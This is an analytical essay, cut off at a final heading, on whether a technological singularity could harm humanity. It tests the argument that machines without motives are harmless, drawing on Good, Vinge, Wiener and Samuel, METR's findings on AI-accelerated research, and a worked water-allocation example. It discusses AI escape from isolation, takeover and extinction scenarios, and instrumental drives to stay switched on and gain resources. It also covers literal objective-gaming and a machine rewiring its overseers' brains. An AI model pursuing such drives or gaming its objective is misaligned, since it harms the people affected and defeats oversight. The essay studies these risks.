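# Could a technological singularity harm humanity, and would a machine with no motives be harmless?

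## Weak and strong singularity, and the argument that a machine without motives is harmless

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee. The word came into the discussion in 1958, when Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, in which accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann probably had ordinary technical progress in mind. The British mathematician I. J. Good brought machines more intelligent than people into the discussion in 1965.

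Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge includes this condition when he quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* and Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) both end the quotation just before the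 word "provided".

Perhaps people omit the condition so easily because many assume that machines are docile by default. They reason that a computer has no hunger, ambition or grudges and does what people ask, so it has no reason to hurt anyone. This no-motive argument is most persuasive for a "weak" singularity, in which machines become very capable but remain instruments. Testing it requires agreeing on roughly what "weak" and "strong" mean and estimating how much of either has already happened.

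### Three uses of "weak" and "strong"

Neither "weak" nor "strong" has a settled meaning here, and the meaning of "singularity" itself is hardly more settled. Sandberg lists nine senses in the literature, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a point beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress in finite time (which few people, if any, think plausible).

Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He illustrates the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of a dog's experience without reaching a single human insight.

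Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a manifesto for people who wanted to bring the singularity about, distinguishes weak and strong singularities by how much the world changes. His "relatively weak" singularity is enormously accelerated economic progress that ends poverty and hunger. He contrasts this with a "Strong Singularity" that people could not comprehend in the same way, and with visions in which the planet's mass becomes computers and every human being becomes an uploaded mind.

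Kendiukhov's definitions are mathematical. A weak singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one when machine intelligence tends to infinity in finite time. Let A stand for the level of machine intelligence and I for the intelligence of the engineer who improves it. While the engineers are human, I stays constant, and Kendiukhov assumes that

dA/dt = kIA

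where k is a constant. That is ordinary exponential growth. Once A has caught up with I, it makes sense to hand the engineering to the machine, so A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = kA²

If t is the time since the handover, the solution is A = 1/(1/I − kt). A goes to infinity at t = 1/(kI), when the denominator reaches zero. As an illustration, Kendiukhov uses processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and supposes that a human brain is equivalent to a hundred of the best computers. Machines then match the brain after about ten years, and the singularity follows a little over two years later.

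Nobody, including Kendiukhov, expects a literal infinity. The infinity in the model marks a change of regime, after which the old trend is no longer a guide. The result depends heavily on how much a more intelligent engineer helps. If Aⁿ replaces A², A reaches infinity in finite time for any n above 1, but grows only exponentially at n = 1. If extra intelligence in the engineer helps only logarithmically, so that dA/dt = kA ln A, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

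Vinge and Kendiukhov use these terms differently. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours is weak in Vinge's sense, but it might be enough to start the runaway self-improvement that Kendiukhov would count as strong. A machine that was as far above us as we are above dogs, but had stopped improving, would be strong for Vinge and weak for Kendiukhov. From here on, a *weak singularity* means that machines surpass people at most intellectual work and change speeds up greatly, but without runaway self-improvement. A *strong singularity* means that machines design ever better successors in a self-reinforcing process that ends far beyond human intelligence. Their intelligence need not become infinite, but it must pass through the human level, so whatever can go wrong in a weak singularity can also go wrong early in a strong one.

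### Whether either is under way

Several people who run AI companies think the singularity has started. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", though he described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". Clark means that AI now speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). His examples include AI work on long-unsolved mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI systems operate remotely.

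That is a weak singularity. Clark forecasts the strong kind later. In May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he gave roughly 60 percent odds that an AI system would be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Both men also have a large stake in the product, so measurements deserve more weight than their statements.

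The measurements appear to disagree. In mid-October Google DeepMind published a safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon and found no significant speed-up of its AI research as a whole. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the figures. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human involvement, and people remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had failed. The company's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This increase of about 30 percent was not statistically significant, and DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to investment and computing power. The report also drew on a survey of only twelve senior staff.

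Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Things may have changed in those six weeks, or the index may have been too noisy to detect a real effect, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than 92 tests.

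Firmer evidence of acceleration comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. From August to October 2026, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints long extracts from METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors). Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, although METR's researchers would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They attributed most of the acceleration to AI, about 80 percent of it according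 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

That figure is uncertain. Infobae also reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may make the models look better than they are, and that growth in the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated such answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), respondents thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees, who knew of past gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates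 of any group. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes that number as almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain.

An acceleration can also have causes other than self-improvement, such as a new technique that speeds up progress once without starting a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times faster than older models on three of four measures. The fourth showed no acceleration.

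The loop at Anthropic still depends on people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, summarizing METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In Kendiukhov's terms, the engineer is still human, but now has a very good assistant. Kendiukhov allows that such a partnership could start faster-than-exponential growth before the machine takes over entirely, and suggests watching for an upward bend in the trend. METR may have found one, but the same bend would appear under the logarithmic rule, which never produces a finite-time singularity.

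### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Even if the pace really has doubled, that is still far from Good's explosion, and David Thorstad (2024) bases his objection on this gap in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that artificial agents able to improve themselves will soon be hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as an ordinary person. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps towards a goal. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that claims this large need extraordinary evidence and have not received it.

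He argues that the history of research suggests the opposite, because good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because the industry added labour and capital while its research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip plants, mines and power supplies are slow to build, and transistors are already approaching atomic size. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, so even steady exponential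 growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than the average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still to be made. The same objection applies equally to predicting an intelligence explosion from METR's one year of data. As a caution against such extrapolation, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model of world population growth that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

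Thorstad is less convincing on when growth must slow. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the design effort applied divided by the resistance of the problem. Thorstad has shown that resistance tends to rise. But machine researchers would increase the effort, and Sandberg concludes from the growth models he surveys that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once people can copy minds as they copy software. Thorstad knows this reply and says that new ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. He is surely right, but that leaves open whether effort or resistance would grow faster, and for how long. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but said it was not confident of this.

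None of this counts against a weak singularity. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he sets aside the more modest economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. The evidence at the end of 2026 makes it plausible that a weak singularity has begun in software and parts of science, but a strong singularity has not begun, and it is unsettled whether one can.

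### Growth is one question and motives are another

The definitions so far describe how capable machines become and how fast. Vinge's distinction concerns the speed and quality of a mind, and Yudkowsky's concerns the scale of the change. Kendiukhov's equations include an intelligence, an engineer, a constant and time, but no term for what the machine does with its intelligence. None of these definitions implies anything about whether the result would be friendly.

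A *motive* is a want that a being has for itself, such as hunger or ambition. A *goal*, as used here, is an outcome towards which a system steers, whether or not it feels or wants anything. A car's navigation system has a goal in this sense, because it works out a new route to the same address when the driver misses a turning. The driver chose that address. A machine has a goal *of its own* when it steers towards an outcome that nobody asked for, perhaps as an accident of its training. It would need no inner life to do so. *Hostile* means acting against human interests, whether from ill will or indifference.

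Capability and goals can then vary separately:

| | Machine without goals of its own | Machine with goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak singularity** | Machines do most intellectual work, and people set every task. Harm would have to come from the tasks, from the way people word them, or from their combined effects. | Some capable machines steer towards outcomes nobody chose. Harm could start with the machine, but people still have a fair chance of noticing and stopping it. |
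| **Strong singularity** | A machine far beyond human intelligence still works only to order. Much depends on who gives the orders and whether anyone can check the results. | The outcome depends on what the goals are. People may be unable to correct them, and indifference could do as much damage as ill will. |

The no-motive argument belongs in the top left-hand cell. The cell below it is harder to fill than it looks, because a self-improving run is a long series of actions towards an outcome. Even if people set that outcome at the start, each generation of machines has to preserve it when designing the next. The Decoder reports Clark's calculation that a method that keeps a system in line with 99.9 percent accuracy per generation falls to about 95 percent after 50 generations and about 60 percent after 500. For the bottom right-hand cell, some people hope that a very intelligent machine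 would see for itself what is good. Those who accept the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, do not count on this.

### The four steps of the no-motive argument

Spelled out, the reassurance runs like this:

1. The machine has no motives of its own.
2. So it does only what people ask of it.
3. So it harms no one unless someone asks for harm.
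4. People can prevent such requests.

If all four steps hold, the machine is harmless. Good had treated docility as a condition that the machine might or might not meet. In this argument, docility follows from what machines are, and step 1 is the only premise about that.

Step 1 is hard to refute. A critic would have to show that a machine wants things for itself, which would require some way of telling a real want from behaviour that merely resembles one. But the argument needs more than step 1, so a critic can accept that step and still reject the conclusion.

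The inference from motives to behaviour in step 2 holds only if nothing except a motive could lead a machine beyond its instructions. One clear case of a machine that has no motives but still pursues something nobody requested would refute it. Such a case could come from a flaw in training. It could also come from the task itself if, as the *instrumental convergence* thesis claims, very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. *Tool AI*, which computes and presents answers or options and leaves the action to people, has fewer opportunities to behave this way than an agent does.

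Step 3 can fail even when the machine is perfectly obedient, because a harmless request carried out exactly as given can have a harmful result. The person may have left out something too obvious to mention, or the machine may have finished before anyone saw the mistake. Requests that do no damage individually can also cause harm, but only when millions of people make the same one.

Step 4 is a practical claim about people and institutions, so evidence about how machines work internally cannot settle it. Harmful requests that got past the safeguards would count against it, as would a machine whose owner is accountable to nobody. The step must hold for everyone who can give the machine orders, including the people who run it.

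## Wiener against Samuel, 1960: can a machine that only follows orders do harm?

The belief that a computing machine does only what people tell it to do is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, which Classics in the History of Psychology reprints, Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and its purpose was to make available what they already knew.

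Lovelace was writing about discovery, not safety. She also left more room for the unexpected than the famous sentence suggests. In Note F she imagined people inventing arbitrary formulae and having the Engine compute them, which would produce numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining. She expected little practical use from this, but her example already shows that a person can give a machine an order without knowing what will result.

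Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered that machines surprised him all the time, largely because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought the opposite view rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing the rules' consequences. Turing added that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of its inner workings, and that Lovelace's sentence seems strange when applied to such a machine. Within a few years, a learning machine was playing checkers.

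### A program that learned to beat its author

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, demonstrated his learning program on television in February 1956 and described it three years later in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. No machine can play checkers by exploring every path to the end. Samuel reckoned that this would take 10²¹ centuries even at three billion moves a second. So the program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was, in essence, a weighted sum:

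score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures a feature of the position, such as one side's advantage in pieces or in freedom to move, and each w is that feature's weight.

Besides the piece advantage, Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He did not supply their weights or even say which features were good and which were bad. The program learned both by playing against a copy of itself. After each move, it compared its score for the previous position with a new score obtained by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. A feature that repeatedly proved uninformative went to the back of the reserve list, and another took its place.

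In a first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features carried the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. The play began extremely poor, but by the end it was approaching what people described as better than average. Samuel concluded that in eight or ten hours of machine time a computer could learn to play better than its programmer.

Samuel did not let the program change the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good, so that rule was in effect part of the order. The learning procedure works equally well for the opposite aim. Samuel pointed out that if the rule's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would get better at losing them as it learned.

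Samuel also had to build in things that a human pupil would hardly need to be told. Two kings against one is a winning position in almost any arrangement, so once the program had stored enough of these positions, every move it considered led to a win and its scoring did not favour the most direct one. Several early attempts at learning failed because the program lacked this "direction sense". Samuel fixed the problem by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay.

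Samuel describes a worse possibility in a footnote. The learning rule adjusted the scoring so that the score of the present position would agree more closely with the score a few moves later. A program that scored positions by counting the squares on the board would achieve perfect agreement, because the number of squares never changes, but its scores would be useless for playing checkers. Only the required term for pieces in the scoring formula prevented this.

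Still, the program was not brilliant. In a draft epilogue of 1980, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel called its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method was good. Players well below master strength had found ways to lead a later version into positions it played very badly.

### The exchange in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used the checkers program as evidence against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that it must therefore always remain under human control. He argued that such programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and so escaped from the programmers'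 "completely effective control".

Much of Wiener's case concerned speed. People may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but only long after it has finished, and an off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know to press it. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work well. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. In another example, the owner of a bottle factory sets the machinery for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped.

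The bottle factory's second fault is that it makes as many bottles as possible when its owner wanted to make money. Wiener connected this with old stories about magic that grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. Wiener's gravest case was a machine that learns to wage nuclear war. Since nobody can train it on real wars, it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener therefore warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

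Samuel's answer appeared in *Science* that September under the same title with "A Refutation" added. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what people have put in, apart from occasional malfunctions. In his view, any "intentions" it seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

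Samuel, who had built a learning machine, is making the no-motive argument here, and it does weaken part of Wiener's case. Wiener had also compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slave who ended up directing his duller Roman master, and claimed that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But the slave had wants of his own, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would have any. Wiener had gone further in a 1949 text, quoted by Vice, where he described each degree of independence in a machine as "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and Samuel's reply to that is fair.

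Samuel's argument does not answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory. The machinery there has no will and defies no one. It does harm because it keeps doing exactly what its owner set it to do.

The phrase "put in" also has two meanings. It can mean that everything the machine does follows from its program and its data. The checkers program's weights were "put in" in this sense, although Samuel could not have written them down beforehand. But the outcome of every programming mistake is also "put in" in this sense, and the square-counting strategy would have been too, even if Samuel had not thought of it. The phrase is reassuring only if it means that somebody foresaw the result and approved of it. That is false of a program that plays better than its author, because an author who could foresee all its moves could play them himself. Samuel's term "subsidiary intentions" hides the change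 of meaning, because a consequence of what someone intends is not always intended.

Two decades later Samuel (1981), commenting on an early paper of Wiener's, still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Yet he endorsed the paper's conclusion, which located the danger of machines in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in an independent will. Samuel objected to blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener told an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". They disagreed surprisingly little, since both thought the faults begin with people. Samuel seems to have thought this settled whether machines are dangerous, though it only shows who is to blame.

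### Ten units of water

A small invented example shows how much damage an innocent order can do. A machine controls 10 units of water. Each unit is worth 5 when it goes to crops. A nearby town needs 4 units, each worth 20 to it, and any water beyond those 4 is worth nothing there. The town takes whatever the machine leaves. If c is the amount that goes to crops, the total value is

V = 5c + 20 × min(10 − c, 4)

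The intended split gives 6 units to the crops and 4 to the town, for a total of 30 + 80 = 110. But the person who gave the order mentioned only crops, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to add that people have to drink. The machine therefore maximizes 5c and sends all 10 units to the fields, for a total of 50. Each of the 4 units diverted from the town adds 5 to the harvest and takes 20 from the town, so the total falls by 4 × 15 = 60.

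The machine harms the town without malice and without breaking any instruction. The sum it maximizes leaves out the town's loss, so it would take the last unit even if water were worth 5,000 to the town, or if the crops gained only a hundredth of a point from it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the general point in 2014 that when an objective covers only some of the variables a system can affect, optimizing it will often drive the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of them.

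Russell's "often" matters. The omitted variable has to compete with the stated aim for something. If the town had its own well, or if the crops gained nothing after the sixth unit, the same careless order could do no harm. The machine must also be capable enough to reach the extreme, as becomes clear if its pump has a limited capacity:

| Units the machine can pump to the crops | Score by the order as given | Total value |
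|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 6 | 30 | 110 |
| 8 | 40 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

Up to 6 units, every improvement in the pump helps everybody. Beyond that, every improvement does harm, while the machine's score keeps rising at the same rate. Someone who tested the machine with a weak pump would find nothing wrong with the order it was given. Speed also matters, as Wiener argued. An engineer watching the town's reservoir can close the valve at 7 units if the water takes a week to flow, but not if the water is gone before anyone reads the gauge.

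An engineer who has seen this problem can fix it by adding a rule that reserves 4 units for the town. Samuel fixed his program this way, one gap at a time. That worked because checkers has few rules and nobody was harmed while he was finding the gaps. People would want a machine that acts in the world to leave a great many things alone, and they tend to discover what those things are only after losing them.

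### Would an intelligent machine know what we meant?

The natural objection is that only a stupid machine would behave like this, because a machine bright enough to run a water system would know that towns need water and that whoever gave the order knew it too. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this objection in 2006, in a dispute with Yudkowsky that *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) follows in detail.

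Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal depends on a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. Such a network might also classify a tiny molecular picture of a smile as a smiling face. The AI might then seem to work perfectly well while it was too weak to make such pictures, but fill the galaxy with them once it became superintelligent. Hibbard replied that this story requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

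Loosemore generalizes this, arguing that such stories assume a particular design, in which a logical engine works out what best satisfies a formal goal and then treats the answer as beyond question. He argues that a truly intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities uncertain and its searches incomplete. If its programmers told it that a plan was a terrible mistake, it would have every reason to suspect an error in its reasoning, and ignoring them would contradict what it knew about itself. Loosemore prefers designs in which many weak constraints together settle each decision, so that no single badly worded goal can override the rest. He says that the roughly seven billion people then alive were intelligences of this type, and that none of the logical type existed.

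Yudkowsky answers that people who raise this objection imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible being that reads the code as instructions and interprets them kindly where the programmer has slipped. No such being exists, so the machine will act on what the programmer meant only if the programmer builds that in as well.

Suppose the machine in the water example understands the town perfectly. It can predict who will go thirsty and how angry the person who gave the order will be. Under the order as given, the literal plan still scores 50 and the intended plan 30. The extra knowledge improves the machine's forecasts but doesn't change how the plans rank. People can also understand an intention without acting on it. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislature intended, and needs to know it to recognize the loophole.

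This also shows where Loosemore's argument from fallibility falls short. Evidence of a mistake gives a machine reason to correct its beliefs about how to reach its goal. But the belief that sending everything to the fields maximizes the harvest is correct, even if the engineer protests. The protest shows that the order was badly chosen, which would affect the machine's plan only if its goal referred to what the engineer wanted and not just to the harvest. A design with many weak constraints would be safer if care for the town were one of them, but someone still has to make sure it is included.

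Loosemore argues more convincingly that a programmer could arrange this by adding code that checks each plan against what people say they intended. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine that aimed to satisfy its programmers might find it easier to rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine would not have to check that plan with them first. In a longer version of the paper, which IEET published, he says that a trivial reordering of the machine's directives, to put asking before efficiency, rules out the scenario.

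I don't think "trivial" is right, but the reply is a good one, and it does defeat the brain-rewiring story as Yudkowsky tells it.

A machine that asks before acting still needs a way to choose what to ask about, because almost everything it does has side effects. If it tracks only crops, it will ask only about crops. An engineer who hears only that a new plan raises the harvest score from 30 to 50 will probably say yes. Asking also slows the machine down, and people wanted it for its speed, so there will be pressure to ask less.

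The British AI researcher Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, gives another argument against the idea of a literal-minded superintelligence. He argues that a machine able to override all human programming could override its goals too, and asks why it would stay bound to a foolish one. It might not, but a machine that discards its orders whenever it judges them foolish no longer does only what people ask. Anyone who relies on Wilks's argument therefore gives up step 2 of the no-motive argument to save step 3.

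Step 3 therefore does not follow. The water machine has no motives, obeys perfectly, and receives no harmful request, yet it leaves a town without water. Hibbard and Loosemore show that such an outcome is not inevitable, since people can try to build machines that act on the intention behind an order. How far current language models do so is a question for experiment. Step 3 can be defended only as a conditional claim, that an obedient machine is harmless if its orders or design take account of everything important it can affect, or if people can see what it is doing and stop it in time. Samuel's program easily met this condition because it could affect only a checkerboard.

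## Vinge's 1993 essay and the futurists' dispute over a hostile strong singularity

Samuel could stop and correct his checkers program whenever he liked. In a strong singularity, the machine would understand far more than the people who might want to correct it. Vinge wrote about that situation in 1993, for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

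### Why Vinge thought a superhuman machine would not be a tool

Vinge thought that Good, who had made docility a condition, understood the runaway but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge's comparison with rabbits takes for granted that a superhuman mind would have goals. People are more intelligent than rabbits, but they also have purposes of their own, and no rabbit designed them. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than its owner and is still a tool. Superior ability frees a servant only if the servant has goals, which Wiener's comparison with the clever Greek slave also assumed.

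Vinge's argument about competition does not need that assumption. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids it lets someone else get it first. Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He also doubted that people could keep control by building rules into the machine or isolating it. He thought effective rules would make it less capable than a rival's machine, and a much faster mind would eventually find a way out of isolation. The motives in this argument are human, so a machine with no wants could still become dangerous because the people building it are afraid of losing to each other.

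In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reports a small piece of supporting evidence. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might try to prevent machines from surpassing human intelligence. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop such machines first.

Still, researchers sometimes agree to stop even when someone else could continue the work. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, points to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to suspend certain genetic engineering experiments and kept to the agreement. But Eden doubts that a ban on AI research would work, because programmers could continue in secret and both armies and companies would gain by cheating. Vinge claimed that if the singularity can happen, it will, but he showed only that stopping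 it would be hard.

Vinge thought the singularity could lead to human extinction, but that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome. He asked readers to think of the different ways people treat animals. He thought a world of superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems. Some might only process signals, while others might be very humanlike but have a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

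Vinge saw more promise in what he called intelligence amplification, in which networks, interfaces and biology make people themselves superhuman. He thought this would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain. It would also let people take part in the change instead of watching it. He suggested teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, decision-support systems that take guidance as well as give it, and direct links between nerves and electronics.

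Vinge had also hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building a machine from scratch, but he admitted that he could not. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", he argued, and millions of years of evolution have taught people to treat competition as deadly. A creature built from scratch might be far more benign. His reasoning resembles the no-motive argument in that it counts the absence of evolved drives in the machine's favour.

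### Hanson's symposium of 1998

Five years later the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from thirteen people, himself included, and Vinge replied to each. The comments were mainly about how fast the change would happen, whether anyone could understand what came after it, and whether superhuman minds would want to rule.

The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, or that everything would change within weeks if it did. Vinge still expected a very fast transition, but he agreed that a slow one would be much safer and said he hoped for it. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the speed of the transition on a mailing list. Hanson pointed out that economic growth had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth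 century without much effect on growth. People have always had more ideas than they could put to use. Finney answered that computers might simply have been too weak so far to matter. That was a reasonable reply in 1998, but it makes the theory hard to test until computers are powerful enough.

Vinge helped his critics by describing how he might turn out to be wrong. Suppose that the effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, H:

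E = c log H

where c is a constant. If H doubles every 18 months, log H rises by log 2 each time, so every doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount, c log 2, to what the software can do. The hardware explodes while the software plods along in a straight line. Vinge called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" and was careful to say that he did not claim it was true. It would show itself in one large software project after another collapsing under its own complexity.

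By contrast, he thought the singularity was probably coming if engineers gave up trying to specify their largest systems exactly and turned to unpredictable, biological methods. Within ten or fifteen years, people might then describe the most powerful systems in terms suited to animals. This was a good guess, if somewhat early. AI companies now train their largest models on examples and rewards instead of writing them rule by rule. Vinge was relaxed about the unpredictability, since people have trusted their lives to animals before. But engineers who train a system never specify its goals directly and can only influence them. Chalmers makes the same point about machines that people create through learning or evolution.

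When Vinge ranked the possibilities on the mailing list that September, he put a very fast takeoff through large distributed networks first. His second was that no singularity happens because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle scenario in which humanity and its machines gradually grow into one larger organism.

Vinge was surprised that most of the disagreement concerned his claim that superhuman minds would be as unknowable to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson thought that a mind with human powers of abstraction could understand a higher one at least in general terms. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer and had come to find such a view more plausible. A superhuman being might have a conscious mind not much deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition.

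Finney objected that people might be able to predict the few things about a superhuman mind that mattered to their survival. A butterfly cannot appreciate human society, but it flies away from large animals, and this crude model of human behaviour serves it well because some people catch butterflies. Predicting what matters to survival is a more useful standard than full understanding. Unknowability is also not a reason to dismiss the danger, because if nothing could be known about such minds, there would be no grounds for expecting them to be friendly.

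The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would dominate us. People and bacteria share a planet, he pointed out, and it is hard to say which of them rules it. Vinge liked the comparison and added that superhuman minds might prefer to live in very different places, such as the surface of a neutron star. But he also remarked that second- and third-rate superhumans might remain stuck here with us. People do, however, kill bacteria in enormous numbers, usually without thinking about it. Bacteria survive because they are numerous, hardy and quick to adapt, and humans are less so in all three respects.

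Vinge's worst scenario again begins with human rivalry. Two states each run a military programme to build a superintelligence. Each believes that whichever succeeds first will win permanently, and each spies on the other with steadily better technology. The race shortens to hours, in which both sides take enormous risks, and Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

Hanson ended the discussion in some frustration. He had chosen Vinge to give the debate a definite target, but concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. The complaint is fair on the question of hostility, because Vinge had opinions about how fast superhuman minds would arrive and how strange they would be, but offered no theory of what they would try to do.

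### Merger and moral progress

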